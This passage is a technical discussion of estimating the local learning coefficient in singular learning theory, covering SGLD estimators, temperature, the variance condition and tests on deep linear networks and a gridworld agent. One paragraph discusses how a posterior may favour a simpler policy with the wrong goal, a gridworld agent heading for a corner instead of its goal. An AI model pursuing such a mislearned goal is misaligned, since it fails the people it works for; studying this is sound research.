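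Cullen and colleagues study grokking, where a network memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. The data set stays the same throughout, so a growing sample cannot explain the change. They use the coefficient to say which of two solutions has higher posterior probability, and treat the timing of the move between them during training as a separate question about optimization.

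### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their experiment with an agent that learns to reach a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. For one choice of training settings they trained 25 convolutional networks from different random seeds, using a standard policy gradient method, and estimated the coefficient at several checkpoints in each of the three phases:

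| Phase | Mean estimated coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up and left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| Toward the top-left region | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| Straight to the goal | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The estimated local learning coefficient rose sharply whenever regret fell. It declined slowly in the second half of the last phase, while regret hardly changed. Both trends fit the idea that training moves to more complex solutions when they lower regret, and otherwise moves gradually toward simpler ones.

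These results are about gradient descent, because Elliott and colleagues did not measure the posterior mass of each phase. They connect their theorem about the posterior to training by letting n be the number of episodes the agent has seen, but they write that the precise relation between the posterior and gradient descent is still unknown.

The theorem also probably does not apply to the first two phases. Elliott and colleagues do not report checking the variance condition for these policies, and it probably fails. An agent that moves only up and left never reaches a goal below it or to its right, so every path in such an episode has the same positive regret. Shifting probability from "up" to "left" then changes the probabilities of the paths but not the expected regret. The gap is zero but the second moment is not, so no constant C can satisfy the condition if the network can make this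 shift.

The first two phases are probably not local minima either. If the goal is one step to the right, a slightly higher probability of moving right lowers the regret. The agent may stay on the plateau because it almost never moves right, which makes the gradient very small. The estimates can still show that the network's behaviour becomes more sensitive to its weights, but the definition of the local learning coefficient does not cover points that are not local minima.

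The timing of the transitions is mixed evidence for the tradeoff. The equation for n* predicts a later switch when the regret gap is smaller. Elliott and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth when it comes later. With a factor closer to 1, a detour reduces the reward's value less, and the agents did take longer to leave the first phase. But they also took longer when the goal appeared in random places more often, a change that Elliott and colleagues expected to increase the incentive to leave. This fits the equation only if the coefficient gap also grew.

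Elliott and colleagues also apply the tradeoff to AI alignment. If Δ exceeds δn/log n, the posterior can put more probability near a simple policy with the wrong goal than near a more complex policy with the right one. In the gridworld, an agent that stopped training in the second phase would head for the corner instead of the goal. This conclusion about the posterior requires the free energy formula to hold at both policies. Extending it to a trained agent also requires gradient descent to favor the same policies as the posterior, which neither experiment establishes.

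## What estimators return at a non-global minimum

Researchers can rarely calculate the learning coefficient of a trained network exactly, so they estimate it by perturbing the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises.

### The standard estimator

For a local minimum w*, Lau and colleagues define

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here E_β is the average over parameters w drawn from the density proportional to

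exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The first term favors a low training loss. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w* that replaces a ball with a hard edge, and γ sets the strength of the pull.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. The chain starts at w*, and each step combines a small move downhill on the loss of a small batch of data, the pull towards w*, and Gaussian noise. The average loss along the chain, excluding an initial stretch, estimates E_β[L_n(w)].

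We can see why this gives the exponent by ignoring the pull and the sampling noise. If the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that t, defined as nβ times the loss gap, has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ, so the average loss gap is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. With a million samples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400.

Sampling noise changes t to t − √β √t ξ_n, if the variance condition holds. A smaller β therefore reduces the noise relative to the signal. The normal model with unknown mean shows why this matters. If the data are standard normal and the prior is flat, the estimate at the true mean is exactly

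½ − βξ²/2,

where ξ is standard normal. At β = 1 this averages to zero, although λ = ½. At β = 1/log n and a million samples it averages 0.46.

### The theorem and its conditions

Elliott and colleagues prove that the estimator converges for their reinforcement learning setup, with regret in place of the log loss. Let w* be a local minimum that satisfies the local variance condition, and restrict the posterior to a small enough neighborhood of w*. If β goes to zero while nβ goes to infinity, then nβ times the average amount by which the estimated regret exceeds its value at w* converges in probability to λ(w*).

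Sending β to zero removes the noise, and sending nβ to infinity concentrates the samples at small gaps, where the volume law holds. Setting β = 1/log n does both. For log likelihoods, *From Global to Local* cites Watanabe's corresponding theorem, which takes β proportional to 1/log n. To use the theorem at a non-global minimum, we again need the variance condition on the neighborhood.

The estimates converge slowly as the number of samples n grows. An expansion in an appendix by Lau and colleagues implies a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 for λ = 100 and a million samples. Squaring the number of samples only divides this error by √2.

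Elliott and colleagues allow β to approach any finite limit, including 1, at an optimal policy, because the noise there is only of order t/√n and disappears as n grows. At a non-global minimum, noise of order √t can remain, and only a small β removes it. Log likelihoods can have this larger noise even at a global minimum, which is why the normal model needs a small β even though the true distribution is realizable.

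### Temperature when the variance condition fails

In Watanabe's planar model, where the truth lies at the centre of curvature, the loss gap is a⁴/2 and λ = 1/4. To leading order, the exponent of the tempered posterior is minus

β(na⁴/2 − √n aξ).

Substituting a = n^(−1/6)s turns this into βn^(1/3)(s⁴/2 − sξ). Everything now depends on whether βn^(1/3) is large or small.

If β = 1/log n, it grows without limit. The posterior then narrows around the lowest training loss, at s = (ξ/2)^(1/3), where the training loss is a quadratic bowl. What the estimator returns depends on the baseline:

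- With the lowest training loss as the baseline, the estimate tends to ½, because one quadratic direction contributes ½.
- With L_n(w*) as the baseline, we must add nβ times the difference between the two training losses. This is about −0.595 β|ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3), so the estimate tends to minus infinity.

If β is much smaller than n^(−1/3) but nβ still grows, the noise becomes negligible and both versions tend to the correct value, 1/4. With a million samples, n^(−1/3) is 0.01. For ξ = 1, and leaving out smaller noise terms, the estimates are:

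| β | nβ | Baseline at the lowest training loss | Baseline at w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log n ≈ 0.072 | 72,400 | 0.54 | −3.8 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The first row is the standard setting. With the baseline we would use in practice, the estimator returns a plausible positive number, but it is twice the true coefficient.

We could also replace L_n by the population loss in both the posterior and the average. Elliott and colleagues call the resulting posterior annealed and point out that it depends on n and β only through their product. The population loss has no sampling noise, so in a small ball the estimate tends to λ(w*) as nβ grows, with or without the variance condition. Keeping L_n but holding nβ fixed as n grows has nearly the same effect. The noise in the exponent is then of order nβ/√n and goes to zero, so the estimate approaches the population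 value for that nβ.

Such estimators measure the geometry of the loss even where the free energy formula fails. In the example where the mean moves along a circle, they would return about 1/4, but the coefficient of log n in the free energy is 1/3. An accurate estimate of λ(w*) therefore doesn't show that the posterior follows the formula.

### What a fixed nβ measures

Fixed values of nβ are common in practice. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 for small transformers. Elliott and colleagues use nβ = 1,000 and generate new trajectories at every step of the chain, so their estimates target the population regret.

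With a fixed nβ, the estimate gives a coarser view of the minimum because the average rise in loss, λ̂/(nβ), does not shrink as the data set grows. In the gridworld, where no episode can return more than 1, the mean estimate in the last phase was 328.69, so the sampled policies had on average about 0.33 more regret than the trained one. A rise this large makes it doubtful that the estimate is close to the limiting exponent, though it may still rank the phases correctly.

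The scale nβ can also change the estimate at a non-global minimum. The split tanh unit has coefficient 3/2 if the smaller network misses part of the truth and 5/4 if it fits exactly. With a mean squared misfit R of 0.0001, the exponent 3/2 appears only when nβ is much larger than 1/(2R) = 5,000. An estimate at nβ = 1,000 would be closer to 5/4, and one at 72,400 closer to 3/2.

A multiplicity above 1 lowers the estimate as well. For the gap u₁²u₂² on the unit square, the noise-free estimate is close to

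½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

This is 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.42 at nβ = 72,400, although λ is 0.5.

### The Gaussian pull

The pull towards w* also lowers the estimate. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction with curvature h adds nearly ½ to the estimate if h is well above the threshold γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if h is well below it. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for their deep linear networks, so the threshold is about 0.000014 for the larger ones. For the transformers, with γ = 0.01, it is about 0.0003. Elliott and colleagues used γ = 200 for their gridworld, so their threshold is 0.2. Curvature depends on how each network scales its weights, so we can't compare these thresholds directly, but a direction with curvature 0.02 would add only 0.045 in the gridworld.

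A non-global minimum raises a more basic problem. The pull discourages distant parameters without excluding them, and some of those parameters have lower loss. Take the polynomial P, with its non-global minimum at θ = 0 and its global minimum at θ = 2, where the loss is lower by 8/15. Moving from 0 to 2 multiplies the density by

exp(8nβ/15 − 2γ).

For γ = 1 and nβ = 72,400, nearly all the mass is therefore near θ = 2, and the exact average would give an estimate of about −38,600.

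Raising γ does not solve this. γ must be at least about 0.27 nβ to keep the mass near θ = 0, but then the pull is much stronger than the quartic loss there, so the estimate tends to zero as nβ grows. In this example no choice of γ makes the exact average tend to 1/4, although restricting the average to a hard-edged ball around θ = 0 would.

A chain that starts at θ = 0 would still give an estimate of about 1/4 if γ is small. To leave, the chain would have to cross the barrier at θ = 1, where the loss is higher by 1/15 and the density is lower by a factor of about e^4,800, and no chain of realistic length does that. The estimator works here because the sampler doesn't explore all of the distribution that defines the estimator.

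Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version gives λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work. *From Global to Local* also treats the question of which region these chains effectively explore as central and open. For a non-global minimum, the answer must depend on the length of the chain as well as γ.

### Trained parameters and unfinished checkpoints

The theorem uses w*, a minimum of the population loss, but training gives us at best a minimum ŵ of the training loss. Under the variance condition, this matters little, because n times the difference in training loss between the two points is bounded, and the estimator multiplies it by β. In the normal model, the estimate at ŵ is exactly ½, compared with an average of 0.46 at w* for a million samples.

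*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, says that the estimate must be positive when its baseline is a local minimum of the training loss. This holds only if the samples stay where the loss is no lower than at that minimum, and P shows that the Gaussian pull alone does not keep them there.

At a checkpoint from unfinished training, the estimator still returns a number. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g, the samples drift downhill until the pull stops them, and the estimate is

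−(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, a gradient of length 0.1 contributes −50 to the estimate. At a saddle, a direction with curvature −h contributes −½ nβh/(γ − nβh) if γ exceeds nβh. Otherwise, the localizing pull is too weak to hold the chain, which moves away in that direction.

A negative estimate can therefore mean several things:

- The point is not close to a minimum. Lau and colleagues name this cause first.
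- The point is a minimum, but the chain has found lower loss elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues describe this as the sampler training the model, and expect it when the pull is weak, nβ is high and the steps are small.
- The baseline is noisy. *From Global to Local* takes it from a single batch of 500 examples. If the loss on one example has a standard deviation of 0.01, this alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 32 at nβ = 72,400.
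- The variance condition fails, and the data used for the estimate are not the data that determined ŵ. The lowest point of the new training loss is then somewhere else, as in the planar model with its baseline at w*.

When an estimate is negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the starting point. Any of these can make the estimate positive even if the point is a saddle, so it helps to look at the loss along the chain before changing the settings. A positive estimate doesn't prove that the point is a minimum, because a hundred directions in which the loss curves upward can outweigh one in which it curves downward.

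The step size ε adds an error of its own. For a quadratic loss with exact gradients and no pull, a direction of curvature h contributes

½ / (1 − εnβh/4)

once the chain has settled. Large steps overestimate the coefficient and eventually make the chain diverge, while small steps may leave it unsettled and the estimate too low. As a diagnostic, Lau and colleagues calculate how often a Metropolis test, which rejects steps with large numerical errors, would accept the chain's moves. They aim for 90 to 95 percent. Their written advice has the adjustment backwards: a low acceptance rate calls for smaller steps, not larger ones.

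### Tests against known coefficients

Most of the validation uses deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their global learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with between 54 and 100 networks in each class. They estimated the coefficient at the parameter that generated the data and at one found by gradient descent. In both cases the estimates followed the formula closely across several orders of magnitude. The paper plots the errors without giving an average, and the relative errors vary widely between networks.

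This test is easier than it looks. First, as *From Global to Local* points out, a randomly chosen optimal parameter may have a larger local coefficient than the global one, so the formula gives only a lower bound. Second, the training labels contain no noise, so every example's loss is zero at the true parameter and never negative elsewhere, which leaves only noise of order t/√n. The experiment tests the sampler but hardly tests whether the estimator works under the sampling noise that the variance condition is meant to control.

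Furman and Lau tested how small batches affect the estimates for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. They compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole data set at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The two gave similar estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports the use of small batches, but the true coefficient was unknown, so neither method's estimates could be checked against it.

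In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland built a stricter benchmark. They generated optimal parameters of deep linear networks, for which they could calculate the local coefficients exactly, added noise to the labels, and compared five samplers. They tested networks of up to about 100 million weights at the most degenerate parameters, but only up to about 10,000 at more typical ones, because the exact calculation limited the network size.

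Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ordered the coefficients correctly more often. In the smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical parameters but too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive versions' estimates had less variance but were consistently too high at typical parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this and show the sizes of the errors only in plots.

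Some failures are also easier to notice than others. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp version returns absurdly large values or no number. In a four-layer language model, SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without any warning sign.

All these deep linear tests are at global minima, and deep linear networks have no other local minima. These networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in a deep linear network the coefficient is always half the local codimension, which is roughly the number of directions that leave the set of minima. For P at θ = 0, that rule would give 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4.

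The closest thing to a test at a non-global minimum is the toy model of superposition. Chen and colleagues' estimates for the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon were close to the theoretical values. But estimation is easy here, because the model is tiny, its minima are only mildly degenerate and the variance condition holds.

Better test cases already exist. The split tanh unit and the ReLU students of Zimmermann and colleagues have known coefficients at non-global minima, and the circle example could test how an estimator behaves when the condition fails. We would want to run these tests before trusting the absolute size of an estimate at a non-global minimum of a large network.

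### Checking the condition on held-out data

The variance condition limits the ratio E[f²]/E[f], which we can estimate. A check could go as follows:

1. Draw parameters w near the trained parameter ŵ, using several values of nβ so that the loss gaps cover a wide range.
2. On data used neither for training nor for drawing the parameters, calculate f for each w as its loss on an example minus the loss of ŵ on the same example.
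3. Divide the average of f² by the average of f, and plot the ratio against the average of f, which estimates the gap.

If the condition holds, the ratio stays bounded as the gap K shrinks. For a realizable truth, it approaches 2. In the planar model, the ratio instead grows like √(2/K), from about 14 at K = 0.01 to about 141 at K = 0.0001.

Small gaps are hard to measure. If the ratio is r and we have N held-out examples, the relative error of the estimated gap K is about √(r/(NK)). Estimating a gap of 0.0001 with ten percent error takes 2 million examples if r = 2 and 141 million in the planar model, so the check needs the most data where the condition fails. The free energy depends on gaps near 1/n, and measuring those would take far more held-out examples than training examples. With less data, we can only see whether the ratio is already rising at larger gaps, and it might still level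 off at smaller ones, as it does when the truth is just short of the centre of curvature.

In a large network, many regular directions can mask one that behaves like the planar model. If a hundred regular directions have a ratio of 2 and there is one such direction, the combined ratio for parameters drawn from the posterior is only about 2.3 at nβ = 1,000 and rises to about 5 at nβ = 100,000. Testing single directions as well would help, especially those in which the loss is nearly flat but the network's output still changes.

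The main papers on estimating the coefficient do not seem to report a check of this kind, though someone may have published one elsewhere. Lau and colleagues leave open whether the condition is reasonable for real data. Held-out ratios would test this directly, at least at the gaps the data can resolve.
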